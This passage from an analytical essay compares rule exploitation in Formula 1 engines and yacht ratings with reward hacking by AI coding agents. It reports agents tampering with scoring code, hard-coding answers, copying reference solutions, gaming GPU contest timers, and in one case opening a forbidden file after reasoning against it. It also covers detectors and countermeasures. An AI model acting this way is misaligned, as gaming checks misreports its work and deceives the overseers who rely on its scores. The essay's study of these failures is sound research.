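Here *V* is the volume that the piston sweeps through, and *v* is the volume left above it at the top of its stroke. A higher ratio allows an engine to produce more power. The *2026 Formula 1 Technical Regulations*, issued by the FIA, motor sport's governing body, limit the ratio to 16, down from 18. Until the end of May 2026, the limit applied only when the engine was at ambient temperature.

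The regulations also specify six cylinders with a total capacity of 1,600 cubic centimeters, so *V* is about 267 cubic centimeters. Each cylinder is 80 millimeters wide. These figures are enough to work out how far the piston's highest position has to shift to change the ratio:

| Compression ratio | Space above the piston (*v*) | Piston's highest position, compared with 16:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4 | 18.5 cm³ | 0.15 mm lower |
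| 16 | 17.8 cm³ | Same |
| 18 | 15.7 cm³ | 0.42 mm higher |

Heat normally lowers an engine's compression ratio. The connecting rod, which joins the piston to the crankshaft, gets longer, but the engine block around it expands more. Hughes reports that manufacturers saw a ratio of 16 fall to about 15.4 in a running engine. Rivals believed Mercedes had found a way to make the rod lengthen enough to raise the ratio instead, perhaps to 18. An ordinary steel rod of the required length, about 120 millimeters, grows only about 0.16 millimeters between 20°C and 130°C, so reaching 18 would take an unusual material or mechanism.

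The claim apparently reached Red Bull through engineers it had hired from Mercedes, and nobody has publicly proved it. F1 Oversteer relays a BBC report that the FIA had tested the Mercedes engine at ambient temperature and when hot, and found it within the limit each time. TheJudge13's *Mercedes cheating claims resurface after Antonelli's championship triumph* (2026) notes that there was still no finding of a breach in November, after Mercedes driver Kimi Antonelli had won the title.

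The size of any advantage is also disputed. *F1 moves to ban engine tricks and brings new test forward* (Noble) reports that rivals put it at up to 13 horsepower, worth 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per lap, while the Mercedes team boss, Toto Wolff, put it at a couple of horsepower at best. *Mercedes, Ferrari poised for surprise F1 engine free-kick* (Waterworth, 2026) reports that the FIA's first review of engine performance, covering the opening five races, ranked Red Bull's engine best. Red Bull's team boss rejected the comparison with Mercedes (*Red Bull explains FIA engine review*, 2026), but Red Bull had a reason to dispute the review, because it gave Mercedes and Ferrari extra opportunities to upgrade their engines.

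### How the FIA changed the test

Ferrari, Audi and Honda complained to the FIA, arguing that a general rule required cars to comply in all operating conditions. The FIA initially replied that it couldn't measure the ratio in a running engine and so had no evidence of a breach. It then worked with the manufacturers on a way to measure how heat changes the ratio. The FIA's *Formula 1 Power Unit Advisory Committee* statement proposed that from August 1 engines should meet the limit both cold and at 130°C.

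According to Hughes in *Mercedes' F1 rivals might now vote down their own engine proposal*, some of Mercedes' rivals wanted only a hot test. That would suit them, because they could then build engines that exceeded the limit when cold. By the arithmetic above, an engine whose compression ratio drops from 16 to 15.4 as it warms could instead start at about 16.65 and still pass a hot test.

The compromise in the FIA's *Amendments to 2026 F1 Regulations* required engines to pass both tests from June 1, 2026, and only the hot one from 2027. The FIA also banned any part that raises, or is designed to raise, the ratio above 16 in operation. This wording covers a part's purpose as well as its measurements, much like the legal definition of a defeat device. The ban may matter more than the hot test, because an engine could in theory pass at 130°C and exceed the limit at higher temperatures. In PlanetF1's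 *Bernie Collins questions FIA compression ratio test as engine temperature gap emerges*, Collins, a former race strategist, says that running engines reach 350 to 400°C.

### Yachts shaped by their measuring points

Yacht designers have exploited measurements for longer, and the results are easier to see. Organizers adjust each yacht's finishing time according to its rating so that yachts of different sizes can race each other. A boat faster than expected for its rating has an advantage. In Good Old Boat's *Idiosyncracies of the IOR* (2012), the yacht designer Bob Perry explains how the International Offshore Rule (IOR) shaped boats designed between about 1970 and 1985. Length and sail area raised the rating because they make a boat faster, while weight and width lowered it.

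Measurers estimated the boat's weight with a formula, using the depth of the hull at a few fixed points, instead of weighing it. Designers therefore drew hulls that reached the full depth at those points and ran as straight as possible between them, which Perry says they called "connect the dots". A rounded hull through the same points would bulge outward between them and displace more water. The angular boat weighed less but had the same depth measurements, so it was rated as a heavier boat.

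The length measurement produced stranger shapes. Measurers located points near the bow and stern where the distance around the hull equaled a set fraction of the boat's width, and based the rated length on the distance between those points. Narrowing the ends of the hull moved the points inward and reduced the rated length. Any hull beyond the points didn't count, so some boats had long overhanging sterns. Many also had a distinct dimple near the rudder, which Perry describes as weird and unnatural. Its only purpose was to improve the rating.

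One exploit reversed the effect of a safety measure. To discourage flimsy boats with a lot of ballast, the rule gave a lower rating to boats that were easier to tip, down to a limit. Designers kept building fairly light boats but moved the ballast higher, which made the boats less stable without making them much stronger. Doug Peterson had lead bolted to the deck of his boat *Ganbare*.

Jerry Milgram exploited the way the rule measured sails. The rule based much of its calculation on the foretriangle, the area in front of the mast. His yacht *Cascade* had no foretriangle, so its rated sail area was only 300 square feet, although it had 800. For the boat's second season, the rule makers introduced a minimum foretriangle, which counted even if a boat had no sails there.

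The rule makers closed so many loopholes that the IOR became, in Perry's words, "hopelessly complex". Their successors changed how hulls were measured. In the 1980s and 1990s, measurers began to record hundreds of points on each hull, according to the Offshore Racing Congress (ORC), which now runs the rating system. Its software uses the shape of the whole hull to calculate the forces on the boat and predict its speed. Because the points are close together, a designer gains much less from running straight lines between them. Some older boats still have hollows left by the IOR, and ORC's *IMS 2026* (2026) lets their owners fill these in without having the boat treated as newer.

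### Ingenuity or wasted effort

GrandPrix247's *Mercedes' engine compression ratio innovation is the spirit of Formula 1* (2026) treats the alleged engine trick as an achievement. On this view, engineers compete partly by reading the rules more cleverly than their rivals, and a team that spots an opening deserves its advantage. Motor Sport Magazine's *The engine compression row that risks overshadowing F1's new era* adds the fairness argument that changing a rule because other teams failed to exploit it would set a troubling precedent. It also gives the opposing argument that the FIA can hardly have intended engines to run at 18:1 when it lowered the limit to 16:1. The FIA says it lowered the limit to attract new manufacturers, and the trick works against that aim if only an established engine builder can get around the limit.

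Yachts provide the better evidence of waste. Perry recalls that the IOR changed so often that racing boats were almost disposable after one season, and that a change could make a boat obsolete while it was still being built. Some of the distorted shapes weren't the best way to win. Bruce Farr and other New Zealand designers built light boats with wide sterns, whose speed more than made up for the rating penalty. But many IOR boats later became good family cruisers, so not all the effort was wasted.

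Competitors' expectations of each other affect which designs they complain about. When every team has flexible wings, nobody gains much from them, and Hughes suggests that the engine caused a dispute because only one or two manufacturers had the trick. A benchmark also has to inform buyers, who don't compete and gain nothing from a clever shortcut. SPEC therefore requires testers to describe their methods publicly, whereas Formula 1 teams try to keep theirs secret.

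The exploit rate in racing therefore depends on what one thinks a rule is for. If the wing test is meant to stop wings from bending too far on the track, Hughes's account implies that every team exploits it. If it is meant to give engineers something fixed to design around, no team does. Competitors still agree on some limits. A team may design its car around a measurement but may not falsify it. Hughes contrasts the Mercedes engine with a 2019 case in which officials found 4.88 kilograms more fuel in a Ferrari than the team had declared. The current regulations forbid teams to alter signals from the sensors the FIA uses to check compliance.

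## AI coding agents and the contests they share with people

AI coding agents design around measurements, as racing teams are allowed to do, and also falsify them, which racing rules forbid. They help test the explanations in the first section because they start with human priors and then go through something like an automated search. Developers first train a language model to imitate human writing, including a lot of code. They then apply reinforcement learning, often rewarding the model's attempts with scores from a test suite. If human priors prevent exploits and selection for high scores causes them, exploits should be rare after the first stage and more common after the second.

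### Before and after training for high scores

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared two models that DeepSeek built from the same base. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from examples of good answers, whereas R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Both worked on the same multi-step tasks, such as tracing a fault through server logs or speeding up a program. A run counted as an exploit if the model's behaviour fell into any of six categories, including tampering with the scoring code, skipping required steps and copying answers from files it wasn't meant to use. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0 to 18.5%).

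The gap is far too large to be chance. R1-Zero had more trial-and-error training than V3 and lacked the examples that V3 had learned from, so the gap could come from stronger search, weaker human priors, or both.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, avoid part of this problem. They tested four pairs of models in which developers had trained the first model further to produce the second, so the second had all of the first one's training. In every pair, the second model exploited its tasks more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in coding tasks and by 43% in others, which makes sense if much of the extra training consisted of coding problems. Some of the increase may reflect ability, because the earlier models sometimes got stuck before they could exploit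 anything.

Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at both low and high reasoning effort. All six exploited their tasks more often at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

Developers can also inspect attempts during training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a second model to read every submission that passed the tests and withholding reward from those it classified as successful exploits. Exploits that the second model missed would still have earned full reward, so such training could favor subtle exploits over obvious ones.

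### Exploit rates and what they count

Thaman tested 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no exploits, o3 had a rate of 11.8%, and R1-Zero had the highest rate, 13.9%. Each model has about 275 observations if every separately scored step and every chain of tasks is counted once, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. Some finer figures don't fit the sample sizes. For example, Thaman reports rates of 0.4 to 0.8% for V3 in each of four groups of tasks, but a single exploit among the 60 steps in a group would already be 1.7%. The group figures must come from more runs than the paper describes or from weighting that it doesn't explain.

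A program classified the runs, and Thaman checked a sample by hand. Three of 50 flagged runs were false alarms, and none of 50 unflagged runs contained an exploit. But a sample that small can't rule out that about 6% of unflagged runs contained exploits. For most of the 13 models, that would be more than the program found.

Harder tasks led to more exploits. Thaman made a harder version of each task without adding any loopholes, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. Honest solutions took a median of 23 actions on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones. Similarly, Volkswagen's engineers turned to a defeat device when they couldn't find an honest way to meet both of their goals.

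Thaman restricted which files the agents could read, protected the scoring code, randomized intermediate results and checked each step. These simple precautions cut the exploit rate across all models from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). The 13 published rates average 4.6%, so the 6.5% probably includes runs on the harder versions. The models were the same before and after, so a rate like R1-Zero's 13.9% depends on the test environment as well as the model.

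Shetty and Jain (2025) report much higher rates on GSO, a benchmark in which agents speed up real programs. A patch succeeds if the program stays correct and gains at least 95% of an expert's speedup. Shetty and Jain gave GPT-5 each patch, along with the tests, the expert's patch and a written definition of gaming, and took the majority of several verdicts. On average, GPT-5 classified 30% of attempts as exploits.

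Only some of these are exploits under the definition used here, because the correctness tests rejected many of them. Exploits that passed made up 18% of attempts on average, and up to 30% for models such as o3. The attempts include honest failures, so exploits must make up more than 18% of the patches that passed. Many would then have failed the speed requirement. Shetty and Jain tuned the judge by checking hundreds of the exploits it flagged. This helps limit false alarms but gives little indication of how many exploits it missed.

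*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) found far fewer exploits on 145 hard programming puzzles with sound tests, even though the agents could read and edit those tests. Exploits here meant hard-coding answers or tampering with the tests. OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) each did this on one puzzle (0.7%), and Anthropic's Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) did it on three (2.1%).

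Claude also wrote 30 programs that took a shortcut, such as giving the same answer for every large input. Gabor and colleagues put these in a separate category. Under the definition used here, a shortcut program is an exploit if it passes the tests it was given. Six of the 30 passed, as did one of Claude's three hard-coded programs, so seven of Claude's 70 passing programs, or 10%, were exploits. The same calculation gives one in 114 for Codex and none for Gemini, which altered a test but also wrote a correct program. A rate of 2.1% per attempt can therefore correspond to 10% of accepted solutions, mainly because Claude failed so many of the puzzles.

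Nine other puzzles had faulty tests that rejected some correct answers. The agents hard-coded answers on four, three and two of the nine, so faulty tests may prompt exploits as well as fail to catch them. Three of Claude's shortcut programs also passed the held-out tests. A GPT-5 judge caught all 12 confirmed cases on the puzzles with sound tests. But people had mostly reviewed puzzles flagged by a judge or another automated check, so an exploit that escaped every check would not be among the 12.

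Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the held-out tests combined them. The study measured the gap between the two, calculated as a program's pass rate on the visible tests minus its pass rate on the held-out tests, rather than how often agents exploited loopholes. Almost every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the held-out tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

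Some of this was clearly exploitation. One agent submitted a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as exploitation because the held-out tests add no new requirements. But a programmer who honestly builds features that work separately but fail together would produce the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which mistakes would explain at least as well as exploitation.

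Zhao and colleagues also let the agents keep searching for better programs. The gap persisted, and in several settings it grew. However, the results varied by agent and search method, so they are only weak evidence that more search produces more exploits.

| Study | What counts | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Any act in six exploit categories, even if the answer is right | About 275 steps and chains per model | 0 to 13.9% |
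| Shetty and Jain | A patch that GPT-5 judges to be gaming | All attempts | 30% on average |
| Shetty and Jain | The same, if the patch also passes the correctness tests | All attempts | 18% on average |
| Gabor and colleagues | Hard-coded answers or altered tests | 145 puzzles per agent | 0.7 to 2.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible pass rate minus held-out pass rate | Not a share of solutions | 43 to 48 points for Claude Code |

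### Current models

Most of these models are now old. Thaman's newest were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Shetty and Jain published their results in November 2025. Gabor and colleagues tried some later models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with different agent software. They found no clear overall trend in exploit rates over time, but rates fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. They warn that exploits may have moved to tasks harder than those in their benchmark.

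*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives September 2026 figures for nine newer agents. These replace the earlier results for o3, GPT-5 and the Claude 4 models as a description of current agents, but they don't measure the same thing, because Phan and colleagues planted an opportunity to cheat in most tasks. In one task, the agent had to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken, while a file elsewhere on the computer contained the coordinates. Noticing a clue to the file didn't count as cheating, but trying to read the file did, even if the attempt failed.

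| Agent | Average over ten categories | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% |

In the software engineering tasks, agents had to fix a bug in a program whose version history contained the official fix, and looking for that fix counted as cheating. This column gives the share of tasks on which an agent cheated in at least one recorded attempt. The percentages imply about 20 tasks per agent, so each task is worth about five percentage points, and an agent with a score of zero could still have a true rate above 10%.

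The low software figures don't seem to reflect general honesty, since GPT-6 Sol never looked for the official fix but cheated at least 90% of the time in six other categories. Investigators had already caught agents retrieving reference solutions on public benchmarks, so developers may have trained some models specifically not to do that. How often a model cheats also depends on the agent software used with it. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with its maker's own agent software and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative, averaged over every category except the one that measures how far a model bends its answers toward the user's views.

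On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer agents did, and they were less likely to cheat after finding one. Better search ability would explain why the newer agents find more clues, but not why they cheat more often once they find one. Some individual categories are exceptions. In creative writing, for example, GPT-5 cheated in 95% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra in 35%.

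Agents sometimes cheat knowingly. On a protein design task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submitted designs because that would misrepresent its abilities, then opened the file in its next command. Where models showed their reasoning in Thaman's study, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, but the typical one presented the exploit as a sensible way to save time.

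Phan and colleagues say that a low score shows only that an agent passed up the opportunities they had planted. High scores should also be interpreted cautiously, because real tasks may offer fewer such opportunities. Cole and colleagues found exploit attempts in only 1.3% of runs on the long engineering tasks described in the first section, using models as recent as Gemini 4 Argon.

### Contests for fast GPU code

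Unlike these benchmarks, contests for fast GPU code give people and AI agents the same tasks. A GPU, or graphics processor, performs many calculations at once, and a kernel is a routine that runs on one. GPU MODE, a programming community, runs contests on a platform called KernelBot. Contestants submit kernels, a program checks each one's output and times it, and the fastest correct kernel wins. The organizers publish all submissions after a contest ends (Zhang, Sirovatka and colleagues, *KernelBot*, 2025).

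Agents exploit this kind of scorer fairly often. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that automated checks rejected 589 kernels by agents, or 14.5% of all submissions. The most common violation, found in 6.4% of submissions, was using lower numerical precision than the task required. Other kernels interfered with the timer, did work where the timer couldn't record it, or saved correct answers and returned them later. Lower precision is a legitimate way to speed up a kernel when the task allows it, so a more lenient judge might not count those cases, which would reduce the rate to about 8%.

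Better tests don't stop every exploit. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes an audit of AI-written kernels, done after two corrections to a popular benchmark, one of which added a hidden set of tests. Two language models examined the code, and the audit confirmed six remaining exploits.

### Fifteen jobs in one launch

One exploit in a GPU MODE contest needs only simple arithmetic to explain. Contestants had to write a kernel that multiplies several groups of matrices, for an NVIDIA chip. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell NVFP4 Hackathon Terms and Conditions*, this part of the contest ran from January 17 to February 13, 2026. An account from kernelboard (2026), GPU MODE's contest website, shows how an agent's entry got a misleading score:

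1. The scorer prepared 15 separate jobs and called the submitted program once for each.
2. It timed all 15 calls together and divided the total by 15 to get the time per job.
3. The agent's program held the jobs back and then did all 15 in a single launch of the kernel.
4. The scorer still divided the total by 15.

The effect was largest on the smallest of the four test cases:

| Method | Total time for 15 jobs | Score per job |
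|---|---|---|
| One launch per job | 15 × 18.75 = 281 microseconds | 18.75 microseconds |
| One launch for all 15 | 72.51 microseconds | 4.83 microseconds |

The kernel appeared to be 18.75 / 4.83 = 3.88 times as fast, mostly because it started up once instead of 15 times. In kernelboard's tests, a launch took about 19.5 microseconds with almost no work to do, and only 24.3 microseconds with 148 times as much work. But a user who needs the result of one job before starting the next can't combine the jobs into a single launch, and would still wait 18.75 microseconds for each.

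In racing, this would count as designing around a measurement. The GPU did all the work, the answers were correct and the timer was accurate. It is still a loophole exploit if the contest was meant to find the kernel that finishes a single job fastest, which is what the score appeared to show.

The program turned the trick off on the test case with the largest matrices. When kernelboard forced it on for that case, the time per job fell by only about 7%, because start-up was a small part of the total. The agent, or the person directing it, had apparently worked out where the trick was worth using. This suggests that one of them understood how the scorer worked, though a programmer who only wanted to process many jobs quickly might have written the same switch.

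Organizers can close this loophole by timing and checking each call before making the next one. A program that postpones a job will then have no correct answer to return. Organizers can also use larger problems, on which launch overhead matters less. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* increased the problem sizes in its benchmark, partly to keep this overhead from dominating the measurements.

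### Checking scores against the speed of the hardware

A GPU can perform only a certain number of operations per second and move only a certain amount of data per second. This sets a lower limit on how long any job can take:

minimum time = the larger of (operations needed / operations per second) and (bytes to move / bytes per second)

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations and move 3 × 10^12 bytes per second (round figures for illustration). Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices by the standard method takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 1.4 × 10^11, which need at least 137 microseconds. Moving the two matrices and their product, at two bytes per number, needs about 34 microseconds. The longer time sets the limit, so a kernel that appears to finish in 40 microseconds has almost certainly not done the full calculation. Some algorithms multiply matrices with fewer operations, so a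 careful organizer would leave a margin below that limit.

This kind of inspection doesn't require anyone to foresee the exploit, but it wouldn't have caught the 15 combined jobs. The GPU really did finish all of them in 72.51 microseconds, so 4.83 microseconds per job must be within the limits of its calculating speed and memory. A limit that included start-up time would have exposed the trick, but that time depends on how the programmer wrote the kernel as well as on the hardware.

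Organizers therefore combine speed limits with other checks. *CANN Bench* (2026) also compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, and it gives credit for speed only if the submitted kernel demonstrably ran on the chip. People review some of the doubtful submissions.

### What happened when organizers added a detector

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes a detector they added to live GPU MODE contests. KernelGuard applies expert-written rules, compares scores with conservative speed limits, and uses a language model to look for exploits that the rules miss. The language model's high-confidence findings become new rules, which take less compute to apply.

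Baslak and colleagues studied 182,798 submissions to three contests sponsored by the chipmaker AMD over 32 days. Exploits made up 3.45% of submissions (4,889 of 141,800) before they added KernelGuard and 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterward, a fall of almost 90%.

The detector may well have caused most of the fall, but the comparison can't establish that because nobody randomly assigned contestants to contests with and without it. Contestants may also try more tricks early in a contest and polish honest kernels later. In addition, the rate is per submission, not per contestant. Contestants made more than 5,000 submissions a day on average, and an agent can resubmit variations of one exploit hundreds of times. If a few prolific accounts had produced most of the 4,889 exploits and then stopped, the rate would have fallen sharply even if everyone else behaved as before.

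The count also depends on which exploits KernelGuard detects. Contestants whose submissions it rejects have a reason to look for exploits it misses, and kernels that use them would be counted as honest. The software's page, *KernelGuard*, describes a default setting and a stricter one that flags more submissions, so the same set of kernels can produce two different exploit rates.

The 3.45% can't be compared directly with the 14.5% in *SOL-ExecBench*, where agents wrote all the kernels, because the two projects used different detectors and different tasks. The gap therefore doesn't show that people brought the average down. Even if both figures were on the same scale, the 3.45% wouldn't show how people behaved, because it combines their submissions with those of agents. If each group made half of the submissions, agents could have exploited the scorer 6.9% of the time and people never, or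 the other way around.

### People and agents under one name

Baslak and colleagues say that both people and coding agents took part, but their abstract doesn't give separate rates for the two groups. Readers can't work these out from the public data either. KernelBot has released submissions from many contests, including three AMD problems. The files described in its *NVFP4 first 3 problems release* record each contestant's user name, code, submission time and score, but not whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

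Such a field would often be hard to fill in. In *Auto-research with codex*, a contestant named sankalp describes using Codex to make a kernel 232 times as fast as the starting version in another GPU MODE contest. The organizers provide a command-line tool that agents can easily use, and their submissions appear under the contestant's name.

Responsibility for an exploit can be just as hard to divide between a person and an AI agent. In *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, an AI agent called Twinkle gives its own account of a contest in July 2026. Over several days, it reduced the runtime of a legitimate kernel to about 29.9 milliseconds. It then read the scoring code and found a way to do the real work before the timer started. This gave a score of 1.2 milliseconds, against 7.1 for the next entry, and briefly put the contestant it worked for in first place. The contestant asked how it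 had managed this, and the entry later disappeared from the ranking. In the public data, this would look like an exploit by a person.

Twinkle's account also suggests why agents might exploit these contests more than people do. The agent turned to the scorer only after trying dozens of honest approaches, most of which failed or made little difference. A person could have done the same, but few people would test so many ideas in a few days. This is one case, and the agent itself wrote the account.

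At least one contest has separated agent-assisted entries from fully autonomous ones. SyFI (2026), a research group at the University of Washington, entered both kinds in a GPU kernel contest at the MLSys 2026 conference. For the agent-assisted kernels, a person set the strategy, mostly in single sentences, and the agent measured and edited the code. For the fully autonomous kernels, the agent also set the strategy. In one category, the group's fully autonomous entry came first and its agent-assisted entry came second. In another, its fully autonomous entry came third. These rankings don't measure how often entries exploited the scorer. But if the organizers also recorded which entries they rejected, they could check whether agents working alone exploit the scorer more often than agents that people direct.

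## Search strength, human priors or inspection

The contests for fast GPU code can't show why people and programs differ, because nobody knows which entries people wrote and which programs wrote. In comparisons across fields, it is usually clear who or what did the searching, but almost everything else differs too, which makes it hard to tell what caused the difference in results.

| Case | Who or what searched | Candidates | What the evaluator missed | Who inspected | Rate |
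|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layzell's oscillators | Genetic algorithm | 20 runs, with many candidates in each | Whether the circuit produced its signal or picked it up | The researchers, with an oscilloscope | At most 50% of runs |
| *t* haplotype in mice | Mutation and selection | Unknown, over 1.5 to 2 million years | Harm to the carrier's offspring | No one, but competition between males has a similar effect | 6 to 12% of mice carry it |
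| GenProg's patches | Genetic algorithm | Hundreds per run | Features that the tests barely used | Other researchers, three years later | 95% of plausible patches |
| Optimized beams | Topology optimization | Up to hundreds of successive designs | That a contact at one point can't carry a load | Engineers looking at the result | 0% or 100%, depending on the mesh |
| European diesel cars | Engineers | Probably few | Driving unlike the test | Colleagues and regulators | 15% to over half of 20 cars, depending on the legal definition |
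| Phone benchmarks | Engineers | Probably few | Speed in ordinary use | Journalists | All but two of the manufacturers examined |
| Formula 1 wings | Engineers | Unknown | Bending at racing speed | Race officials | Every team, by one account |
| Tool-use tasks, tested by Thaman | AI agents | One run at a time, after long training | Skipped steps, copied answers and similar shortcuts | A program, with a sample checked by hand | 0 to 13.9% of runs |
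| GPU contests | People and AI agents | 182,798 submissions | Work done outside the timed period | An automated detector | 3.45% of submissions, then 0.37% |
| Long software tasks in *SWE-Marathon* | AI agents | Five runs per agent and task | Nothing that earned an agent a reward | Several layers of checks | 13.8% of runs attempted an exploit, and none profited |

These rates have different denominators, and Ulurmak and Kurban warn against pooling even the ones for AI models. Still, the table gives little support to the idea that more candidates always mean more exploits, since some of the highest rates are for engineers who probably considered only a few designs. But those engineers are in the table partly because somebody caught them, so experiments that change one factor at a time are better evidence.

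### Optimizing harder against the same evaluator

One way to test search strength is to keep the evaluator fixed and optimize harder against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this with reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. Asking people for enough judgments would have been expensive, so a large reward model supplied them instead. Smaller reward models trained on those judgments served as evaluators. In one set of experiments, a language model wrote *n* answers to a question, the evaluator selected the one it scored highest, and the large model then provided that answer's "true" score.

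As *n* grew, the average true score first rose and then fell. It followed this formula:

true score = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

The distance *d* measures how far the selection shifts the answers away from what the language model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the evaluator, and a better evaluator has a smaller β relative to α. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

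The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Suppose that an evaluator is at its most useful when it chooses from 19 answers (an invented figure). The formula then gives:

| Answers to choose from | Share of the maximum improvement |
|---|---|
| 2 | 52% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 19 | 100% |
| 100 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 48% |
| 8,100 | 0% |

The evaluator didn't change, so stronger selection caused the true score to fall. Reinforcement learning against the same kind of evaluator also raised the true score and then lowered it. But these results are average scores, not exploit rates, and the true score came from a model rather than a person.

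In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the strength of the agent instead. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game, and made the agents stronger mainly by enlarging their neural networks. In one traffic simulation, cars had to merge onto a highway. The goal was to shorten commutes, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, while larger ones stopped the cars they controlled on the ramp. This raised the average speed, even though the people in the stopped cars never got to work, because the more numerous cars on the highway no longer had to slow down.

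Stronger agents earned a lower true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size, so the change would have been hard to predict from smaller networks.

Zhao and colleagues report a more recent case, in which a programming agent submitted a memorized table of answers as a compiler. Earlier in the same run, the search had produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search ranked programs by their score on the visible tests, so it kept the table and dropped the compiler.

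In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had three AI models try to speed up 43 GPU routines over 100 steps. The agents saw how fast each routine ran by itself, but the real goal was to speed up training of a whole model. The share of tasks with a better visible score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real improvement after 10 steps, and 57.8 points higher after 100.

That increase overstates the effect of search on exploitation. An agent that hasn't yet improved its visible score can't contribute to the gap, so the gap would probably grow even if the share of apparent improvements that were real stayed the same. Some of the failures may also be genuine speedups, since a routine can run faster without making much difference to a larger program.

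How much optimization is safe depends on the evaluator. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the reward model experiment with newer models and varied the number of comparisons *M* from which the evaluator learned. They proved that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*)

where *K* is the square of the distance *d* above. Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, the comparisons contain too little information to support further improvement, and more optimization risks exploiting the evaluator's errors.

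More data helps slowly. When Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000, √ln *M* grew by only about 40%. The peak scores in their experiments closely fitted √ln *M*, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest evaluator. An organization that wants to search much harder may therefore need far more data to keep its evaluator reliable. Aouad and colleagues tested this only with a model as the judge, and list tests with human preferences as future work.

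### When more search does no harm

Larger networks did not earn less true reward under the other four flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues tested. One rewarded an agent playing the Atari game Riverraid for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the true goal was a high score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. But some agents found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

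Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, explains why a flawed score can be harmless. If an evaluator gives every solution ten points too many, it still ranks them correctly, so choosing the top score is safe. Gao and colleagues show that if an evaluator's errors are ordinary random noise, choosing higher scores still raises the true score, but by less than the measured gain. The true score falls only if the errors become large among the very highest scores, as when a program gets a record time by copying the answer.

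A language model's capability is also distinct from the strength of the search. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters under the same evaluator. The larger model wrote better answers from the start and gained less from selection, but both peaked after almost the same amount of optimization. The gap between the evaluator's score and the true score was also nearly the same for both.

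Longer reasoning does not always lead to more exploits. The six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested exploited tasks more at high effort than at low effort overall, but each did the opposite on at least one task. Two Claude models exploited tasks most often, or tied for most often, when they did no explicit reasoning.

A weak search can be enough when a loophole is easy to reach, as it was for Kali in program repair. Wahi describes how a single change to the instructions of an AI system that looked for defects made it use the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred. The share of its explanations that the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more accurate at identifying defects.

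The best evidence that search strength affects how often loopholes are exploited comes from cases where exploits score highest but a weak search rarely finds them. Two examples are the bacteria with a higher mutation rate and the larger networks in the traffic simulation.

### Solutions that people overlook

Human priors should prevent exploits if people rarely think of solutions that exploit a test. Psychologists have found that people tend to miss one large class of solutions, those that remove something. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) reports eight experiments in which participants could solve a problem by adding or removing something.

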